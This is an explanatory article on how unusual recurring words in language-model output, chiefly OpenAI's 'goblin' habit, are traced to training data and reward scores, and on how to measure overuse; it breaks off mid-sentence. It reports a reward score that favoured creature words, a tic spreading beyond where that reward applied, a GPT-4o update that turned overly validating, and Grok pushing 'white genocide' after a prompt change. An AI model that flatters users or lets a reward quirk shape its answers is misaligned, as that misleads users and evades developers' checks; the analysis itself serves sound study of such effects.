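# Tracing an unusual recurring word in a language model's output to its training data and reward scores

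## What counts as an unusual word pattern, and where in training can it enter?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, many of which use some words or images far more often than a person would. The best-known example is "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies it as one of 21 words whose use in scientific abstracts had jumped since 2020 for no evident reason and which ChatGPT-3.5 overused compared with human authors. A more recent example is "goblin", which OpenAI's GPT-5 series often used in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit largely to one reward score. Tracing such a word means working backwards through several stages of training, more than one of which may have contributed.

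### Tokens, tics and motifs

The unit of prediction is the token: a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary. At every step the model gives each token on the list a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Vocabularies differ in size. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, five with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and the smallest with 64,256. The smallest model therefore cuts the same text into more pieces. A rare word may be one token in one model and three in another, so studies of overuse generally count words. (Linguists also say "token" for each running word in a text, and some of these studies follow them.)

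*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". A word that appears only once, such as "goblin" in a single answer, is therefore not a tic. Neither is a word that recurs because the subject requires it, such as "valve" in a manual on pumps. Incidence, the share of responses that contain the word at least once, measures only recurrence. Someone has to read the passage to judge whether the context needed the word.

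That judgement matters because most tics are not mistakes. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models, which used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. They classified 307 uses in context and found only four defective, but 52.8% were optional, meaning correct but unneeded. Some of these (24.1% of all uses) rejected a view that nothing in the context had raised, and others (28.0% of all uses) made a correction that added nothing new, for instance because the answer had already ruled the view out. In the human texts, the optional share was 33.3%. The size of the gap is approximate, because the human figure rests on just 33 uses and a language model assigned the labels before an audit.

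Some habits involve a motif, which is an image, character or plot element that recurs, sometimes in different wording. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent each of four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse" and 26.5% a character named Elias. A word count catches the lighthouse motif because a lighthouse is hard to describe without naming it, but it would miss a recurring plot twist. *Echoes in AI* (2025) makes the same point about 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for a Kafka story. Measures of vocabulary can pick up the frequent word "bakery", but they cannot quantify repetition in the plot.

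An extra "goblin" or "lighthouse" does little harm, but it is worth tracing because a word is easy to count, and the same training effect could just as easily have produced a habit that nobody can count, such as flattery. A search for stock phrases will not find flattery reliably, since a reader has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Wu and colleagues recall a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model overly validating; OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals did not detect the change, and the company later withdrew the update.

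### The stages of training and how a word gets in

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage starts from the checkpoint from the previous one. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints for its six models, but commercial developers normally keep theirs private.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which is 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model. A word can enter at this stage because it is common in that text or because it usually follows some phrase. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" to 1950s articles in which a scanner had run two columns together. GPT-3 consistently completed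 snippets of those articles with the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. From what is public about the three models' data, they infer that the term probably came from Common Crawl, a scrape of the web. It is an inherited error rather than a tic, but a tic can enter by the same route. Pretraining can also pass on other models' habits through synthetic text, which software generated or rewrote. *K2-Horizon* reports using roughly 10 trillion tokens of such text in pretraining.

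Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective collection of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. It uses the term for any phase between pretraining and later training on a target task, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text. A word that was rare on the open web may be common in this narrower mix. Some of the text may already look like chatbot conversation. For example, K2-Horizon's mid-training data include chat-formatted transcripts of AI agents at work.

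Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and the basics of following instructions. If the people or older models that wrote the examples used a word unusually often, the new model will tend to pick it up.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on these pairs directly. The older method first uses them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the chatbot to raise that score. Either way, a word can enter if it appears even slightly more often in the preferred responses. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) showed raters pairs of abstracts, and the raters chose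 the version with more typical chatbot words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward had selected pairs with a large difference in those words, so ordinary preference data would probably show an even weaker signal, spread over far more comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, called rollouts. A reward model or an automatic check scores each rollout, and an update makes high-scoring ones more likely. A word can become more common because it raises the score. It can also become more common just by appearing in successful rollouts, since the usual update credits the whole rollout, including phrases that didn't contribute to its success.

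The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation. It steers the model without changing any parameters, so it is not a training stage. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, even when asked about a baseball player. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, in a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that Grok appeared to behave normally the next day. A prompt can also hide a habit. The programmer Simon Willison noted in September 2026 that Claude's system prompt now includes an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", so anyone who measures Claude with the prompt in place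 may undercount those words.

Training pipelines do not always follow this order. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team ran reinforcement learning separately for five domains, merged the resulting models into one, and then did a final round of SFT. An investigator needs to know the actual order of stages before drawing conclusions from the stage at which a word appears.

Each route should leave its own trace, though most traces have an innocent double.

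| Route | Trace it should leave | What can blur the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The checkpoint at the end of pretraining already overuses the word when it continues ordinary text | Text from other models may have brought in their tics |
| Mid-training | Incidence jumps between the last pretraining checkpoint and the last mid-training one | The data may contain chat-style answers, so the jump resembles an effect of SFT |
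| Supervised fine-tuning | Incidence jumps between the checkpoints before and after SFT, and the example responses often contain the word | An earlier model may have written the examples, which puts the origin further back |
| Preference training | Incidence rises from the checkpoint before preference training to the one after it, and preferred responses contain the word more often than rejected ones | Preferred responses may be longer, with more room for any word |
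| Reinforcement learning | Incidence climbs during the run, and rollouts with the word outscore rollouts without it on the same prompt | The habit may spread to prompts where no score favoured it |
| System prompt | The word goes away when the operator removes the prompt, with the parameters unchanged | A habit that the model learned under one particular prompt also weakens without it |

Juzek and Ward also list some possible causes that are not in the table: the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms (including the one that splits text into tokens), sampling settings, and the genre that the user asks for. They found no evidence that architecture or algorithms were responsible for "delve" and similar words. They base this partly on two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share an architecture but respond differently to text full of such words. The two versions differ mainly in that only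 the chat version received fine-tuning and preference training.

### Presence, correlation and cause

"The word came from the training data" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest evidence that a model learned a word pattern from its training data is that the word occurs there. This is almost always true of a common word, so it is little evidence of where the pattern came from. Hamilton and Mimno searched the later training data of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data are public. Of the 78,958 stories they found, 3,053 (under 4%) contained at least one of the 11 words most typical of the lighthouse stories, compared with 88.3% of the stories that the four models generated. "Elias" occurred 52.7 times per million words in the training stories and 2,428 times per million in the generated ones. OLMo 3 could therefore have learned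 the name from these stories, but it would have used the name far less often if it had only matched the rate in the data. Something else made the name more common, and Hamilton and Mimno leave open what it was.

A stronger claim is that the word correlates with a higher score or a favourable mark. In the preference data for two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, Peng and colleagues found that the preferred answers were more likely than the rejected ones to contain "not X, but Y", by 14.7% and 26.5% in relative terms. This would be expected if preference training taught the habit, but also if raters liked longer or livelier answers and those answers tended to contain the construction. Even a score that rewards the word itself doesn't prove that the score caused the habit, because its effect may have been too weak to matter, or the developer may have trained the model on a different score.

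Only the causal claim answers the question of origin: the word would be rarer had the data or the score been different. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give this an exact form for a whole training stage. Let Y(1) be some measure of the finished model's behaviour when the stage took place, and Y(0) the same measure for a model that skipped the stage's updates and went through all the others. The effect of the stage is

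τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

For a verbal tic, Y can be the share of responses that contain the word. Suppose a chatbot uses "goblin" in 10 of every 1,000 responses, and a copy trained without the suspected stage uses it in 2. The stage then accounts for 8 of the 10, and the other 2 have a different source. Developers normally train only one of the two models, so Y(0), the rate without the suspected stage, is missing. They can measure it by ablation, which means retraining without the suspected cause, or they can estimate it. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with an approximation that avoids retraining, and test the method on tasks such as image classification and toxic text detection, which are much simpler than a chatbot's prose style.

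Comparing the checkpoints just before and just after SFT shows how much the model's use of the word changed during that stage, whereas τ in the formula measures the effect in the finished model, after later stages may have amplified or removed the habit. Measuring the effect of SFT as a whole also doesn't identify which examples caused it. To find them, the investigator has to keep the SFT stage and change only the suspected examples.

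Much of the published work on chatbot style shows only correlation, and the better papers acknowledge this. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that human feedback is probably the decisive source of one overused rhetorical figure, emphatic self-correction. It concedes that its measurements cannot confirm this, because they compare human writing with finished chatbots and include no model from before the feedback stage. Peng and colleagues had such models and saw the construction become more frequent along the training pipeline, but they write that only controlled retraining would test which stage or data caused the rise. Hardly anyone outside the company behind a commercial chatbot could run that test, since the data, scores and intermediate checkpoints are usually secret.

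## How did OpenAI trace "goblin" to a reward score?

OpenAI had the live traffic, rollouts and scores needed to investigate "goblin". It published its account on April 29, 2026, after one inquiry in late 2025 and another after GPT-5.4's release in March. OpenAI concluded that a reward score meant for one ChatGPT personality was higher for answers that mentioned creatures, and that the habit of mentioning them then spread to answers to which the score was never applied. The evidence about the reward is fairly good, but the evidence for the spread is weaker, and some of OpenAI's own figures don't fit that explanation well.

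### The first count, after GPT-5.1

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check those words too. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

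The post's text gives no baseline for either word. A 175% rise could mean going from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11. OpenAI writes that the prevalence did not look especially alarming at the time, so it was presumably low. Comparing live traffic before and after a launch also picks up changes in what people ask about, though those changes would have to be large to nearly triple the use of one word.

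The habit probably predates GPT-5.1. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility and links to a Reddit thread about the names ChatGPT gives people. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post, dates the words' first appearances in one user's chat history. "Gremlin" first appeared on November 23, 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and then frequently in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared on March 27, 2025, probably also from GPT-4o. One user's chats can't show how often ChatGPT used the words overall, but they do show that it used them before GPT-5.1.

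Ace Linguist suspects that the vocabulary came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves gremlins or "art goblins". OpenAI made a deal for Reddit's content in 2024 and reportedly made one for Tumblr's, but the blogger acknowledges that it is unknown whether the models in question were trained on that text. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already writes occasionally. The model may have learned the words from general training text and then used them more often because of the reward.

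### The split by personality

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, 2026, the date on its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user pants2 complained that ChatGPT now used "goblin" in almost every conversation, as in "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI links to this thread and says it had also noticed the rise. This time it looked at which users were getting the word in their responses.

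ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

Nerdy's share of the mentions was therefore about 27 times its share of the responses (66.7 / 2.5). That figure compares Nerdy with ChatGPT as a whole, including Nerdy itself. All the other settings together produced 33.3% of the mentions in 97.5% of the responses, so the comparison between Nerdy and everything else is

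(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often, on average, as responses elsewhere. This figure includes repeated mentions within a single response. If Nerdy responses repeated the word more than others did, they were less than 78 times as likely to contain it.

OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but factors other than training could also set Nerdy conversations apart. People who choose a nerdy mentor may talk more about games and fantasy, where goblins are common. The prompt also asks for playfulness, which might lead any model that associates goblins with playfulness to use the word. The blogger Ace Linguist saw mentions of the creatures in casual chats but never in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the blogger always addressed in an authoritative voice. OpenAI itself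 writes that the prompt "partially explained" the quirkiness.

Replaying the same conversations with and without the Nerdy prompt would separate the prompt's effect from that of the users' topics. OpenAI's goblin post reports no such replay, although the company had a suitable method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company looked for disallowed content and deception by taking representative GPT-5.4 conversations, having GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelling the results automatically.

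A chart in the post compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 under each personality, and it is harder to explain by the prompt alone.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If these figures are rates rather than raw counts, mentions under Nerdy rose about 40-fold in two releases. A change in the model is a much more likely cause than a change in the prompt's wording or in who used it, which would have had to be enormous to produce that rise. OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions.

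### The reward comparison

OpenAI then used Codex to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because a question about folklore may lead to both more mentions of goblins and higher scores than a question about tax. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word.

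The difference between the two average scores is the reward uplift. OpenAI reports that the uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage counts every dataset with a positive uplift equally, whether goblin answers scored 0.01 or 3 points higher, so it doesn't show how much the score favoured the word. Particle.news' *OpenAI Blames Mis-Tuned Rewards* reports that the reward model favoured creature words "in 76.2% of its dataset", which wrongly implies that there was only one dataset.

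OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The missing dataset count matters less than the missing size. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the score were unrelated to the words and each dataset were equally likely to show a positive uplift or not, 16 or more of 21 would show one about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the probability would be even lower. This calculation assumes that the datasets are independent. Codex also compared an unstated number of reward signals, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. But the signal that stood out belonged to the personality OpenAI already suspected, so a coincidence is unlikely.

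The size of the uplift matters more, because a consistent but tiny preference might have done very little. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the reward was strong enough to drive a 40-fold rise.

It is also unclear whether the score rewarded creature metaphors in particular or playful style in general. Near the start of its post, OpenAI says that it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". Its later description begins with a reward for playful style, and creature words happen to appear in some of the rewarded examples. Replacing "goblin" with an equally playful image that has no creature in it would lower the score if the first account is right, but would hardly change it if the second is. OpenAI reports no such test. Either reward would make the word more common, but the fixes would differ, because a reward for playfulness in general could go on to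 promote some other word.

OpenAI also doesn't explain why the score favoured creatures. The Nerdy prompt may offer a clue, because it includes an instruction that the strangeness of the world be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". If the reward judged answers against similar instructions, mentioning a goblin would have been an easy way to satisfy it. In the thread that pants2 started, one user pointed out that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine", so a creature's name can convey hidden complexity in one word. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post that collected hypotheses about the habit, quotes the suggestion that models trying to write well without understanding good writing become fixated on one or two tricks. Any of these theories could be true, but none explains why the model settled on goblins rather than other fantasy figures, such as wizards.

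OpenAI writes that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour and that the Nerdy reward was one of them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) goes further and reports that a single reward mechanism was responsible.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, yet a third of the "goblin" mentions came from other settings. To find out whether the style was transferring to those settings, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in the samples with the prompt, they increased "by nearly the same relative proportion" in the samples without it.

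Equal relative increases can differ greatly in absolute size. Suppose that incidence rose from 1% to 4% under Nerdy and from 0.02% to 0.08% elsewhere (invented figures, as OpenAI gives none). Both would have quadrupled, but the first would have risen by 3 percentage points and the second by 0.06. The smaller rise could still add many uses of the word, because the other settings produced 39 times as many responses as Nerdy.

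OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training. Transfer would make the two rates rise together, but so would a common cause, such as another reward in the same run that favoured creatures under every prompt. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward (an ablation) would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

The figures from live traffic also fit poorly with a rise in the same relative proportion. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under Default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. Both sets of figures may still be correct if OpenAI tracked a single training run that covered only part of the change between the two releases, or if later training made the word less common in ordinary answers. OpenAI does not discuss the difference. Judging by live traffic alone, the word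 spread mainly to the personalities that sound most like Nerdy.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment prompted by the goblin case. They told a small open model to mention a goblin in every answer, then asked it thousands of ordinary questions. When asked what time it was in Perth, for example, it mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then used SFT to teach small models to imitate these answers, with the same system prompt before every example, and counted how often the trained models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

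When a model was trained under a persona prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely within that prompt, with goblins mentioned in 63.8% of answers under it and 0.4% under the others. The gap was also large, at 61.9 percentage points, when the persona was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. On this evidence alone, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed there.

Persona training, which had barely affected answers under other prompts before, had a larger effect when the model already tended to mention goblins. In another version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on the goblin answers with no system prompt, after which 46.4% of its answers under the other prompts mentioned a goblin. Training under the persona prompt then raised that figure to 68.0%. This may be closer to OpenAI's situation, since ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins and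 gremlins in some answers before GPT-5.4. But the comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed examples instead of using rewards, and those models mentioned goblins far more often than ChatGPT's default personality probably did.

### The search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data

OpenAI also attributes the spread partly to a loop between reinforcement learning and SFT. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in later rollouts. OpenAI reuses some of those rollouts as SFT examples, and says that training on them makes the model "even more comfortable producing the tic". Reusing the outputs in preference data could have a similar effect. The loop would help explain how the tic can reach ordinary answers, because a model can learn the word from a reused answer without the Nerdy prompt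 or the Nerdy reward.

To support this, OpenAI searched the SFT data of its next model, GPT-5.5, and found "many datapoints" that contained "goblin" and "gremlin". It does not report their number or share of the data, or whether earlier models wrote them. Some were presumably fantasy stories, where goblins are expected. The search shows that GPT-5.5 could have learned the words from this data. It would be stronger evidence for the loop if OpenAI had shown that the examples came from rewarded rollouts, or that the words were more common here than in earlier models' SFT data.

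OpenAI investigated further and found four more tic words, "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", in addition to the original two. It found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but does not describe how it judged this. Pigeons and raccoons have little to do with fantasy, so the model seems to have picked up a habit of mentioning small, slightly disreputable creatures rather than one particular word. Filtering the data for "goblin" alone would have left much of that habit in place.

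### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's live traffic dropped. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had begun to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else. The drop confirms that the Nerdy prompt was eliciting many of the mentions, but it isn't evidence about the reward, because withdrawing a prompt does not undo any training.

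For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Making both changes is a sensible way to get rid of the word, but it is less useful for finding the cause, because if a later model stopped using "goblin", readers could not tell which change was responsible. OpenAI has not reported retraining a model with only the reward signal removed, or how often any model trained after the changes uses "goblin".

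These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often in live traffic than GPT-5.4 did. This is the post's best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from the SFT data, which contained the words, but OpenAI does not say whether the old reward was also active during the model's reinforcement learning.

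Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The list matches the tic words from the investigation and leaves out frogs. OpenAI posted the Codex prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub before it published the explanation, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* noted that the instruction appeared there twice.

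Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, then plotted the use of creature words in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's staff confirming the trend across GPT models and saying that Arena used no instruction against gremlins. This is a useful outside check that the trend exists, but it doesn't show what caused it.

An instruction of this sort only suppresses the word. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for anyone who wants the model to mention the creatures freely. Riedl, a researcher interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026), called retiring the personality a quick fix and expected other habits to slip through in the same way.

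OpenAI's system cards add little. The GPT-5.5 system card came out on April 23, six days before the post, and its chapters on training data and alignment do not mention goblins or verbal tics, although employees had already noticed them. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning, but does not connect any of them with the goblins. Chief executive Sam Altman returned to the subject soon after GPT-5.5's release, joking that the next model would come "with extra goblins", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon*.

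## How can overuse of a word be measured?

A percentage rise like OpenAI's first figure for "goblin" means little without the starting rate and the number of responses measured. A useful measurement also needs a rule for what counts as a use, and a comparison that shows how often the word would appear if the model didn't overuse it.

### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is incidence. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues define it separately for each model, language and kind of task:

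I = (responses that contain the word at least once) ÷ (all responses examined).

A response with one "goblin" counts the same as a response with fifty. The rate per thousand words counts every use:

R = 1,000 × (uses of the word) ÷ (words in all the responses).

Neither measure shows whether the context called for the word. For that, Wu and colleagues propose contextually unwarranted incidence:

U = (responses with at least one unneeded use) ÷ (all responses examined).

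A reader calculating U only has to judge the responses that contain the word, since every other response counts as zero. U can rise while I falls. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses mention goblins, and 8 of those are about fantasy games, where goblins belong. I is 1.0%, and U is 0.2% because the other 2 responses don't need the word. If 6 of 1,000 responses mention goblins after an update, and none of them need to, I falls to 0.6% while U triples to 0.6%.

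Wu and colleagues offer these formulas as a protocol for future studies and report no new data. In the April version of their paper, they scored eight models on a composite index, but they removed those scores from the current version, so the scores are unsuitable to cite.

Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), a report by a company that tests AI models, shows how much incidence and a raw count can differ. The company searched the messages and reasoning of Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, in 2,655 runs. A run is one attempt at one task and can take hundreds of steps. The model wrote "fuck" 316 times in 50 runs, but 241 of those uses came from two runs in which it got stuck in a loop. In one of them, it was asked to find an asteroid's orbit and wrote a single reply of more than 500,000 characters that kept repeating the same few sentences.

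| | All runs | Without the two looping runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,655 | 2,653 |
| Runs with the word | 50 | 48 |
| Incidence per run | 1.88% | 1.81% |
| Uses | 316 | 75 |
| Uses per 100 runs | 11.9 | 2.8 |

Leaving out the two runs with loops removes 76% of the uses but hardly changes the incidence. Incidence is usually the better measure for tracing a habit, because looping is a separate fault that would have multiplied whatever words the model was repeating.

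The count also depends on which forms of the word are included. Vals AI excluded the programming language "brainfuck" and the gene name "FucK", which is uncontroversial. It also excluded censored forms such as "F*CK". In one run, the model wrote "F*CK" 787 times and the full word only five times. Counting the censored uses from this run alone would raise the total from 316 to 1,103 but leave the incidence at 50 runs, because the run was already counted for its uses of the full word.

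Investigators also need to count reasoning separately from messages to the user. A second report, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), searched 200,353 runs by 102 models. Models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 33 graded runs, but never in a message to the user, so a search of messages alone would have missed all 33.

### Choosing a baseline

A word is overused only relative to a baseline, and the obvious baseline is human writing. The human writing should be of the same kind as the model's, since people write differently in an encyclopedia and in a chat. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compares casual chat with film and television subtitles, coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and model essays with essays by American school students. The essays match best, because the students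 and the models had the same seven assignments. Subtitles are a looser match for a conversation about whether to rent or buy a home.

Recent human text may also include writing that language models helped produce. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A baseline from that year would already contain some of the overuse, so it would make a model's overuse look smaller than it is. Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is safer, but it misses ordinary changes in the language since then.

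An earlier model is a better baseline for finding out when a habit began. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs on the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, while its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, swore in none of 198. On the Code Migration tasks, Vals AI counted swearing in 42 of the newer model's 260 runs and none of the older model's 140. Both models did the same kinds of task, so the tasks can't explain the difference, but anything Xiaomi changed between the two releases could.

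Comparing models on pooled tasks is riskier. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 8.2% of all its runs, but half of the runs with swearing came from ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its executable. It swore in 67% of its ProgramBench runs (133 of 198) and 4.4% of its other runs. A test with a larger share of ProgramBench tasks would have produced a higher figure for the same model.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Wu and colleagues point out that Xiaomi replaced the service behind its MiMo models on September 25, 2026, three days after launching V2.6 Pro, but kept the names. They recommend recording the exact time, system prompt and settings for every response.

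The third option is the same model under another setting, as when OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. This isolates the effect of the setting because the model's parameters stay fixed. Clark and colleagues used a related baseline that keeps the content fixed instead. They had a translation model translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the same meaning could be expressed without it. Translation favours common wording whoever wrote the original, so a drop alone proves little. The differences between models are stronger evidence. Unusual word pairs became much rarer in text from nearly all the leading models, but their frequency changed little or not at all in text from two older Llama models and the base version of OLMo 3.

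Comparing training runs may require more than one run of each kind. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with or without a penalty for length. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Without either the length penalty or a second penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the share of shorter phrasings (such as "knew the answer" over "knew that the answer") ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the seed. With any length penalty, every seed led to a strong preference for the shorter form. Someone who had trained only one model without the length penalty could have concluded that the penalty had no effect, or that it fully explained the preference.

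### Correcting for length and clustering

Longer responses have more room for any word. If a model uses a word once per 10,000 words on average, and the uses are scattered at random, the chance that a response of L words contains it is about

1 − e^(−L/10,000).

If a word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at each position in an answer, it will appear at least once in about 2.0% of 200-word answers and 9.5% of 1,000-word answers. If a model started writing answers five times as long, the share containing the word would rise almost fivefold, even if the model used the word at the same rate per 10,000 words.

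The share of runs containing a word can also understate an increase if the new model writes less. Fireworks made Ember-1 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and says it trained the new model to match K3 with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Vals AI found swearing in 1.8% of Ember-1's runs and 0.5% of K3's, a ratio of nearly four. If the two models did similar tasks and Ember-1 wrote 40% less, the ratio per word would be closer to six.

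The usual correction for length is to divide a word's count by the total number of words, but this only suits words that can appear anywhere in a response. An opener such as "Great question!" appears at most once in a response, so its rate per thousand words falls as answers get longer, even if every answer starts with it. Cutting all responses to the same length can also undercount words that tend to appear late. Vals AI found 112 replies in which Inkling 2 Small used the swear word, 95 of them past the midpoint of a run, so keeping only the opening steps would have missed most of them.

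Comparing texts of similar length avoids both problems. To compare sentence structure, Clark and colleagues sorted sentences into five length bands, averaged within each band, and combined the averages using the same weights for every model. The same method works for whole responses.

Run length can also create a misleading link between a word and an outcome. Of the 48 graded runs in which Inkling 2 Small wrote the word, 46 failed, compared with about 75% of all graded runs. Vals AI concludes that swearing doesn't predict failure, because most runs failed anyway and 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing. Using swearing to detect failure would indeed miss nearly all failed runs, but that doesn't explain why runs with the word failed more often. Long runs may be more likely both to fail and to contain the word, which appeared in 29 of the 370 runs of at least 500 steps and in none under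 100. Comparing runs of similar length on the same tasks would show whether any link remained.

Uses of a word can also cluster within a conversation. Once "goblin" has appeared, it is part of the text the model is continuing, and the model may use it again. Ten answers from one conversation therefore carry less information than ten from different conversations. The usual remedy is to resample whole conversations. The investigator draws conversations at random from the data, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before, then recalculates the measure. The investigator repeats this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

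With Inkling 2 Small, about 37% of such resamples would leave out the run about the asteroid, which contains 185 of the 316 uses, so the margin around the total count would be very wide. The incidence would barely change, since leaving out that run removes one run of 50.

### How many responses does it take?

Suppose a word appears in one of every 2,000 responses from an older model, and an investigator wants to know whether the word's rate has doubled in a new one. If it has, the expected counts in 2,000 responses from each model are one and two. The older model would produce no examples 37% of the time, and the newer one 14% of the time, so the comparison would be nearly useless.

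The standard formula gives the number of responses needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

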